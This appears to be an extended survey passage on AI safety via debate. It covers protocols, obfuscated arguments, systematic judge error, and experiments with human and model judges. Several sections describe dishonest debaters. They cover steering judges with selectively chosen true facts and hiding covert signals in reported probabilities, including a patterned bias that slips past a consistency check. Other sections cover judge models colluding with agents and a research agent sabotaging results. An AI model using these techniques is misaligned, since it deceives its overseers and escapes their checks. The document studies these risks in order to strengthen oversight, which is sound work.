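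The opponent helps less with the other two conditions. Alice can't foresee which half of the range Bob will dispute, so both counts need to be defensible. But Bob's choice tests Alice's claims, not whether the judge understands the subject. Bob can also expose an easy trick, but this helps Bob only if the judge sees that it was a trick.

The early evidence was informal. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. The one-pixel limit is not a serious handicap, because if one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win. An opponent who declines to reveal it in effect concedes the point.

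### Why theorists expected so much

The theoretical case borrows from complexity theory, the study of how much work problems need as they get larger. It replaces the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The more help H gets, the more kinds of question it can settle:

| Help for the judge | What the judge relies on | Class of problems | Example |
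|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Adding up a list of numbers |
| One adviser | There is an x for which H(q, x) says yes | NP | Solving a large sudoku |
| Two debaters | There is an x such that for every y there is a z … for which H says yes | PSPACE | Deciding who wins from a position in Go, with a limit on moves |

In the second row, the adviser finds a completed sudoku grid that the judge could never have found, and the judge checks it. No such short proof is available for the claim that White can force a win at Go, because White needs a reply to everything Black might do. But if two perfect players finish the game, a novice can count the score. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With optimal play, a debate can settle any problem in this class in a polynomial number of statements.

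The table understates what a single adviser can do. Theorists have long known that one untrusted adviser can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE if the judge asks suitably random questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why an opponent is still useful. The theorem covers tasks with an exact mathematical definition. It no longer holds when some steps consult a black box, such as human judgement, which returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Debate between two advisers still works in that case.

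The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that H never errs on the final step. Optimal players look ahead, so if H would give a wrong answer at the end of any line of argument, a player who benefits will try to steer the debate there. If Alice could count on H to miscalculate 29 × 31, she could safely claim 173 primes. The second assumption is that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and say that debate with real people needs extensive testing.

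### Cross-examination

Researchers at OpenAI did some of that testing in 2019, with people playing the AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used physics puzzles that confuse most judges but that the debaters understood well. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the judge has to decide what happens to the water level (it stays the same). They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

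In free-form debates, the dishonest player dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the conversation away from weak points. The researchers therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim, as in the prime game. But the dishonest player could then change what a claim meant. Suppose a player says that the bubble makes the ice push aside "less water". This is true compared with a solid cube of the same size, but false compared with the water that the cube will melt into. A player who can wait to see which part of the argument is attacked can pick whichever meaning is convenient.

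Cross-examination removes that choice. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, so when asked "less than what?", it has to commit to an answer before it can see how the debater will attack. If copies contradict each other, the debater can quote their answers to the judge. Human players can only approximate this, for instance by playing in pairs, but it is easy to rerun a language model without the later messages.

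In theory, cross-examination also extends the range of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too.

### Obfuscated arguments

It did not help with the next problem. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes arguments that are false because of a few bad steps among many, where neither debater knows which steps are bad. Random checks are little help. If one step out of 1,000 is bad, checking 20 steps finds it only 2% of the time.

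Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Alice claims that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can prove that Alice is wrong but can't say which half of the argument fails, since knowing that in every round would amount to factoring the number. Alice can likewise object that Bob's proof must contain a mistake, without being able to say where.

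Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and Barnes and Christiano found that they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, a dishonest debater has either reached a true claim or made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

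The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake. The judge can see the same thing when the argument is honest. Accepting any argument in which nobody can locate a flaw would let obfuscated arguments win, but rejecting long arguments whenever someone alleges a hidden flaw would make long honest arguments lose too.

The theory's debaters have unlimited computing power, so they avoid this problem by finding every flaw. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. In the table, this lowers debate from PSPACE to the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. The second adviser then no longer adds much to what a single adviser could prove.

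### Writing out every step

Doubly efficient debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues put forward in 2023, deals with obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Finding a flaw now takes Bob about as much work as following the argument, so an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing even if the opponent has unlimited computing.

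Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice works through the published studies and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. People might disagree about the flaw, so Alice states the probability that a human rater would see it, say 3/4. If Bob disputes that probability, raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

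The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgements can affect the conclusion. Even when K is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires tens of millions of ratings of the disputed step, although constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary.

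*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by counting the bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge has to read. If Alice writes out a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find which step Bob disputes and three more for that step's result and two inputs, then checks only that step. This result assumes debaters with unlimited power and a judge who reads those bits correctly. The paper lists realistic debaters and human judgement among the open problems.

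Writing everything out is not always possible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may reach a conclusion by a short computation, while the version that people could check is too long for it to produce. Similarly, an experienced doctor may be right to trust a diagnosis that would take a book to justify to a layperson. To use debate in such cases, designers have to go back to splitting claims and exploring only some of the pieces, which makes obfuscation possible again.

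### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed for cases where Bob may be unable to find the flaw. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the next round Alice splits that sub-claim, and human judgement settles the last sub-claim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only for naming the direction of the error correctly.

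Suppose Alice defends a falsehood with ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with calling the whole claim false. If Alice then picks a sub-claim to attack, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she has to show where Bob is wrong and she doesn't know which sub-claim is false either.

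The cost falls on honest arguments that are fragile. Bob can defeat a correct argument by calling many of its sub-claims doubtful, unless the argument would survive a few failures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. They prove two things:

- An honest Alice with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every sub-claim in it, comes out ahead against any Bob.
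- For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who holds Alice's average reward down, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power.

Unstable arguments lose even when they are true, which makes the protocol safer but somewhat less useful. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error. The guarantee is also weak. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/256, although the last round alone can give up to 1. The amount of computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each split, so the splits have to stay small.

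### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a sub-claim for the next round or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a question support a conclusion because 66 of them do. If most do not, at most 49 support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him about a 26% chance of finding a misdescribed paper. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and wins. The claim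 that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a thousand ranges would fail for the same reason.

Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, with at least a one-in-four chance of following the lie at each level. One run then reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 runs catch a lie 95% of the time, even though the full tree ends in 970,299 statements. As with the conference schedule, extra checks also make it more likely that an honest argument is wrongly rejected. If one rejection defeats an argument and the judge wrongly rejects one true statement in a hundred, an honest Alice would pass all 190 runs only about 15% of the time.

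The new guarantee is stronger than the one from 2025 because it holds for each question, not just on average over many. Honesty is now also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, whereas before, beating a dishonest Alice might have required a Bob tailored to her. Li and colleagues prove that in any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, the number of human judgements must grow at least as fast as it does here, so designers who want slower growth will have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

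In the example of the 66 papers, Bob does little more than choose at random, which the judge could do alone. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* develops protocols with one adviser for computations that consult human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. The protocols also require everyone to fix the whole computation at the start. An opponent could still be useful when nobody can do that and someone has to inspect each split as Alice proposes it.

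### Advisers who partly share the user's goals

All of these protocols give the two systems exactly opposed goals. The result of Collina and colleagues on competing advisers instead requires the advisers' goals to average out close to the user's. Some weighted average of their payoffs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, must stay within ε of the user's payoff (up to a constant) for every action and state of the world. Under this condition, if a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user the best action, then in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse with the competing advisers than with the aligned one.

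The proof can be illustrated with two of the medical models, whose biases towards their sponsors' drugs cancel, so that the doctor's payoff is the average of the two models' payoffs. Suppose the doctor is doing 0.1 worse than with an aligned adviser. If either model switched to complete candour, the doctor's payoff would rise by at least 0.1. The average of the models' payoffs would rise by the same amount, so at least one model would gain by switching, which means the situation was not an equilibrium. The proof assumes the doctor would act the same way whichever model became candid, which is true if candour reveals the best treatment.

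In another version, the doctor tests all the models and uses only the best one. The guarantee then holds without any assumption about what the doctor could learn from a candid model.

Competition does not help when the advisers share a bias. If every medical model favours drugs over surgery, so does every weighted average of them, and adding a competitor helps only if it is biased towards surgery. The result also does not cover collusion, because this kind of equilibrium means only that no adviser can gain by changing course alone, and several could still gain by acting together. The first version of the result assumes that the doctor knows how each model will behave in conversation and responds perfectly.

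Collina and colleagues tested the averaging assumption by having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt. The best weighted mixture of these ratings matched the original prompt's ratings much better than any single rewording did. But rewording a prompt produces scattered errors that tend to cancel, while models trained on similar data, or for similar approval, may err in the same direction.

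### What a safety case assumes about the judge

A developer who relied on debate would have to defend its assumptions for a particular system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer has to show that the agent has learned to debate well, that debating well means giving mostly correct answers, that the agent will stay that way in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

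The second of these claims depends on the human judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that random mistakes will cancel out over the course of training, so only systematic error matters, and that this error has a known limit. They leave out questions that involve value judgements because they expect people to be less biased about technical ones. People can't judge every debate, so a model that imitates them does much of the judging, and its systematic error must be limited too. The model might also misreport human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Since it doesn't need to be very capable, they suggest testing that it can't scheme.

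They also assume that step-by-step argument favours the truth, but they name a way it might not. A term could change its meaning between branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but the prover-estimator debate used in their sketch doesn't include it.

Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to gather evidence about the judges. In mathematics, a developer could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, though success there might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, the developer could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody can yet say how low the rate of systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving judges better tools, selecting judges more carefully, and letting debaters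 block the kinds of claim that people reliably get wrong. Such a blocking rule would require knowing which kinds of claim those are.

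## What an honest debate can still get wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the rules of debate that might let it tolerate some systematic errors even if nobody knows where they are, provided they are rare.

### Rare mistakes in unknown places

The theory of debate starts from a hypothetical long computation that consults people at many points and would reach a safe answer if run in full. Running it in full is impractical, so the debaters argue about the result and people judge only the point in dispute. Irving represents the people as a function H: X → ΔY, which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability for each possible answer in Y. It returns probabilities because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Repeating the question corrects for random errors but not systematic ones.

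Irving assumes that the human, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace H's answer with any other.

Letting a debater overwrite evidence protects the judge. Suppose Alice's statement is false, and she could win only by steering the debate to questions that people get wrong. Those questions make up at most an ε-fraction of the total, so Bob can mark exactly those and correct the answers. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

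Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob mark 100. If Alice's case rests on a single human judgement, Bob marks it and wins. If it rests on a majority of 150 judgements, all in her favour, he reverses 100 of them and still wins. With 300 judgements, all in her favour, she wins because 200 stay on her side. But people may also have wrongly answered up to 100 of the questions she relies on, so to be sure of winning with a true statement, she needs more than 400 judgements that ought to go her way. As with the protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments, this safety means that some true but fragile arguments lose.

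A list that marks every possible question would be far too long to write down, so Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. Once the debaters know what they are debating, the designers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a human answer comes up, they restart Cliff from the saved state and ask whether to reject that answer, so the marking can't change to suit how the argument is going. They also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers.

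The weakness is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance. Irving would prefer to build up the marking as the debate proceeds but isn't sure how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. It is also unclear how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

### An error rate that nobody can measure

Irving considers two sets of questions over which the fraction ε could be measured, those that people normally receive and those that come up in debates between trained systems. The two sets could be very different. Debaters might bring people strange questions that rarely arise elsewhere, and most of these could fall within the 1% that people get wrong.

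That causes trouble whichever set the rule uses. If Bob may mark 1% of ordinary questions, he can mark nearly all the strange ones that decide debates, and few honest arguments will survive. If he may mark 1% of the questions that come up in debates, the protocol is safe only if people answer 99% of those correctly. Developers can collect these questions by running the trained debaters, but they would still need to know the right answers.

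Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post. Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known correct answer to check theirs against.

Wei Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one program. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of its answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. This assumes that Bob marks questions after learning the topic, as he does in the version with Cliff. The same could happen with people, since the questions that bear on the safety of one bridge are a negligible share of all the questions anyone might ask. Using a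 narrower set of questions, such as those about bridges, would limit Bob, but developers would then need to know people's error rate on that set.

Irving replied only to the point about measurement, with two suggestions. A team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want from it, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

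The first suggestion can reveal only errors that extra effort removes, so it misses any mistake the experts share. The second finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but people may err more often than that. If they do, the guarantee does not apply, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought Irving's model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under stress, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. In Irving's model, whether a person errs depends only on the question. If it also depends on how a debater presents the case, a debater can create errors as well as look for them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Human judges who explained their verdicts sided with the debater using a biased argument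 in 121 of 196 cases.

### Juries and the errors that remain

More judges might help if they make different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias the jurors share.

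Diversity can make a panel of judges more accurate. Suppose seven judges are each wrong about 30% of claims. If their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong about only 13% of claims. If they all have the same blind spots, the majority is still wrong about 30%. Carro and colleagues found something similar in their tests, where discussion among model judges helped only when the panel was diverse.

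But even the independent jury is less safe than the 13% figure suggests, because a dishonest debater doesn't pick claims at random. If 20 different claims would serve its purpose equally well, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them would fool the majority, and a capable debater may be able to tell which. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claims a debater could find, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

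Training can make the remaining errors harder to catch without any dishonest intent. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans to have AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe while people review the results. They argue that training on the reviewers' approval concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose reviewers catch 80 out of every 100 mistakes, and training removes every kind of mistake they catch. The agents now make 20 mistakes where they used to make 100, but the reviewers catch none of the 20. Their miss rate has risen from 20% to 100%, so a measurement taken before training no longer holds. An estimate of ε could go out of date in the same way.

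Bowkis and colleagues consider debate as one remedy because it splits a hard judgement into smaller ones, but some of these are still difficult. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Experts may disagree about that, whereas existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often this is true in safety research.

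A judge can also assess every study correctly and still combine the results wrongly. Suppose that each of ten studies has an even chance of missing a scheming system. If they miss it independently, all ten do so about once in a thousand times. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how such systems behave, and there is a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong and none of the studies would detect anything. The chance that all ten miss the system is then at least 20%, and a judge who assumed the studies were independent would underestimate it by a factor of about 200. Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing protocol deals satisfactorily with correlations like this.

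### Winning without answering the question

Accurate judges might still decide a debate on something other than the question. Joe Collman's *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* (2021) gives the example of a debate about 2 + 2. Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that the judge should reward such answers. A judge who cares about consequences may well pick Bob.

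The judge can use Bob's plan whoever wins. But the verdict also trains the debaters, and a win for Bob encourages them to volunteer valuable information in future. Bob could say "4" before describing the plan, but if answers have a maximum length, that leaves less room for the plan. Collman argues that, with the best possible play, debaters will nearly always have something to offer that is worth more than an answer to the question. The judge's instructions may not prevent this. Those in the original proposal, to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing", even seem to favour Bob.

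Collman expects debaters to change gradually, first clarifying and extending their answers, then adding unrelated information, and finally leaving the answer out. He was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play before a judge who cares about consequences, but less sure of the practical implications.

He also didn't claim that the result must be bad. A system that always supplied the most valuable information would be very useful. But it would be difficult to train, because developers guide a system by choosing its questions, and they lose that control if it ignores the questions. They may also have chosen questions on which they expect honest answers to win. A debater who can change the subject can look for one on which the judge is easier to fool, and grand plans to save the world might be such a subject.

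Most of the remedies that Collman considers are partial:

- Yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions largely remove the problem in practice. They also limit what the system can do, and could be unsafe when the right response is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.
- Developers could throw away the answers in every debate that a person judges, and use only answers from debates judged by a model that predicts people's verdicts. The person might still vote for Bob in order to influence the training.
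- A judge committed to following rules might hold out for longer, but a debater could argue the judge out of that commitment.
- A third system could argue for keeping to the rules. If it had an argument that reliably worked, though, the debaters would already have anticipated it and answered the question.

He thought the problem would be smaller in protocols where each judge sees only a short piece of the argument. A judge who reads the conclusion "break the rules" without the argument for it will probably keep following instructions.

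One commenter questioned whether a sensible judge would behave this way. The judge could name "4" as the correct answer and still act on Bob's plan. If rewarding irrelevant answers is harmful, a rational judge would see that and refuse. The commenter argued that either there is no problem, or the judge is irrational or has been manipulated, which is a different objection to debate.

Collman agreed that much depends on whether debaters can manipulate the judge, and added that everyone has inconsistencies that debaters playing optimally would exploit. His main concern was that if judges are sometimes right to reward an irrelevant answer, developers can't treat such an answer as a sign that something has gone wrong.

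Another commenter asked why the judge would have any incentive to pick Bob. Collman compared the situation to a burning building where someone has just asked what time to have lunch. One debater shouts that there is a fire, and the other suggests one o'clock. Hardly anyone would vote for one o'clock, and a person who did would be a worrying judge in other ways.

A fire is an easy case because the judge can check it and it is more urgent than lunch. The commenter's objection is stronger when the benefits of Bob's plan are speculative and the harm to training is clear. Nobody seems to have tested how often judges would give in. Debate experiments usually offer the judge two fixed answers to the same question, and Collman expects little trouble in that format.

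### Steering with true statements

A debater can also use an honest, winning argument to change what the judge believes about a different question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also benefits if the judge thinks neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

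The effect can be large. Suppose there are ten true facts about the damage, all equally strong evidence that the bridge is unsafe. Five are twice as likely if the cause was poor maintenance, and five are twice as likely if it was a design flaw. A judge who starts out undecided about the cause and hears all ten will remain undecided. A judge who hears only the first five, and takes them for a fair sample, will think poor maintenance 32 times as likely as a design flaw, or about 97% probable. Both judges correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but the second would give a confident and poorly supported answer if later asked about the cause.

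The opponent has little reason to step in, because it gains by showing that the bridge is safe, and disputing the cause won't help with that. The prosecutor in the economic model also steered a judge without lying, but that judge knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation and allowed for it. The judge of the bridge debate doesn't know how the debater picked the five facts.

Holland and colleagues describe the debater's aims as U = Φ + λΨ. The task objective, Φ, is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses. The latent objective, Ψ, measures some other effect of the conversation, and λ is the weight the debater gives it. When many arguments are almost equally good at winning, even a small λ can decide between them. Suppose one argument wins 95% of the time and leaves the cause open, while another wins 94.5% of the time and points to maintenance. If Ψ is 0 for the first argument and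 1 for the second, and λ is only 0.01, the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.955.

Rewarding wins does not create this preference. Holland and colleagues assume the debater has it and don't test whether trained debaters do. But if a system acquired the preference elsewhere in training, the reward for winning would do little to remove it, because the debater loses so few debates by having it.

Holland and colleagues rely on other research to show that language models can steer beliefs in this way. They cite *Lying with Truths* (2026), by Hu, Huang and colleagues, to illustrate how models can manipulate beliefs with evidence, without making directly false claims.

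### How small biases add up

Holland and colleagues base their mathematical results on doubly efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability for each step of a long computation and the protocol settles the step at random using that probability. Bob makes his own estimate and challenges hers if the two are too far apart. Since both are estimates, he has to allow for small differences, and Alice can hide a signal within that allowance. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if a hidden fact is true and lowers every probability by Δ if it is false.

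The record of a whole debate may reveal a great deal even when each step reveals almost nothing. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks much like one that lands heads 49% of the time. But over 10,000 tosses, the first averages 5,100 heads and the second 4,900, with a typical chance variation of about 50, so someone who sees the total can tell which coin it was about 98% of the time. Assuming the steps are uncertain enough to carry a signal, Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of Δ, until the record has revealed much of what there was to learn.

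The protocol allows Alice a smaller bias than the coin example does. In the least sensitive case, where K = 1, the theorem limits her bias to just under 1/2,400. Her chance of winning then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the computation reaches the answer she is defending. To reveal the hidden fact as clearly as the 10,000 tosses did, she would need about 5.8 million steps, each close to a fair coin toss, which is far too many for a conversation with a person but not for a computer program.

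This result is about leaking information, not misleading someone. Ψ here measures how much a reader could learn about the hidden fact from what the judge sees, whether or not the judge notices. A debater that hinted at poor maintenance in every debate, whether or not the hint was true, would score zero because its hints would not depend on the facts, but it could still mislead every judge who believed it. Holland and colleagues mention another version of Ψ that rewards moving the judge's belief towards a chosen target, which is closer to steering, but they prove nothing about it. Their theorems apply most directly to a debater that passes covert messages to whoever reads the record, possibly another AI system.

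### What a consistency check can catch

Bob also has a second kind of challenge, meant to make such signals harder to send. Besides disputing a single step, he may claim that Alice's probabilities have been consistently too high or consistently too low over the last W steps. The judge compares her probabilities with estimates based on human judgement and averages the differences. Random errors tend to cancel in the average but a steady bias does not, so a longer window can expose a smaller bias.

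The theorem limits Alice to a 1 in 150 chance of winning against an honest Bob if she keeps up a bias of 1/(d√W) or more, where d is 150 in the case above and W is the window length in steps. An honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. With a window of 10,000 steps, the check catches a steady bias of 1/15,000, less than a sixth of what a dishonest Alice could get away with before. If she stayed just below that bias, she would need about 225 million steps to reveal the hidden fact as clearly as before. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to improve on the old limit, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

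The check looks for errors that lean the same way. Alice could instead raise and lower her probabilities in an agreed pattern, and reverse the pattern if the hidden fact is false. Her errors would average out to almost nothing over the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still decode the message. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and does not make the record confidential. They suggest restricting who can read it, shortening debates or changing how precisely debaters report their estimates, but they haven't worked out how each change would affect the verdicts' accuracy.

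Such a check would be even harder to use on the debate about the bridge. In the mathematical version, every step has a correct probability, so the judge has something to compare Alice's figures with. But a debater who picks five true facts out of ten has said nothing false. To object, the judge would need to know what a fair selection looks like, which requires knowing about the facts the debater left out.

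## Debate with human judges: what the experiments found

The case for debate depends on whether people can recognise a good refutation, and we can find that out only by experiment. In nearly all the experiments, one debater argues for the right answer, the other for a wrong one, and the judge picks between them. As in assigned consultancy, if a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the truth advantage is twice the judges' accuracy minus 1, so it is zero when they are right half the time.

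### Debates about a hidden passage

In the first experiments, two studies published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges hard reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text, along with arguments that other people had written for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, whether there was one round or two, as Carro and colleagues note in their review.

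Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, who also used human debaters, got a better result a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). According to *Arguing for the Truth*, a later study of debate between language models, the judge could not see the passage and relied on the debaters' arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal. Judges could keep questioning the debaters until they were satisfied, with a small penalty for each turn. They were right 84% of the time in debates (a truth advantage of 0.68) and 74% of the time in assigned consultancies (0.48).

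Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of the errors in consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should make fewer mistakes, but more skilled advisers should be better at obscuring evidence. One of the researchers later said that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancies. That researcher and Michael judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. Those were about a fifth of the correct verdicts, so the other judges must have been right only about 81% of the time.

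Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, which let them vary the debaters' skill. For example, they had a model write several arguments and submit the one that a judge model rated highest, or revise its draft in response to criticism. Both methods made the models better at arguing for right answers relative to wrong ones, so debate became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Consultancy became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. The effect carried over to judge models that had not been used to shape the arguments. Human judges who could not see the passage were right 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% for people who answered without help.

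### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on subjects about which people already hold strong views, unlike stories they have never seen. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change and had them judge factual claims with help from either two opposed AI advisers (debate) or one (consultancy). Debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across the two subjects. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who had started out misjudging the claims, gained 4.7%.

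Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in October 2026, with 507 participants and topics on which most people have only weak opinions. They picked ten technologies and scientific advances, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror molecules. For each, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of narrower statements that fitted them. For example, someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that the United States only researched supersonic airliners in the 1970s, when in fact it banned supersonic passenger flights. About half the participants started with the false general belief.

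Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and each participant judged one debate. The judges knew little about the subject and were not allowed to look anything up, but no text was hidden from them. A separate group questioned a single adviser, which defended either the true or the false statement.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
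|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Mean confidence, from 0 to 100 | 58.2 before, 67.9 after | 57.4 before, 73.4 after |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline with consultancy was not. Only four of the debate group's 38 initially right answers became wrong. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, about half of the 38 would have become wrong, although the group's accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points because it started below 50%.

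The changes in the consultancy group look much more like deference. If the adviser disagreed with about half of the 80 participants, and nobody abandoned an answer it supported, then 34 of roughly 40 people switched to its answer. They switched about as readily when the adviser was wrong as when it was right, and ended up more confident than the people who had read a debate.

The 57.6% figure comes from one of three groups that read a debate and gave a verdict on their own before discussing it with others. Accuracy in the other two groups rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% (105 people), but neither gain was significant by itself. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and a gain of that size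 among so many people is very unlikely to be luck. Even after this gain, the truth advantage is only 0.17.

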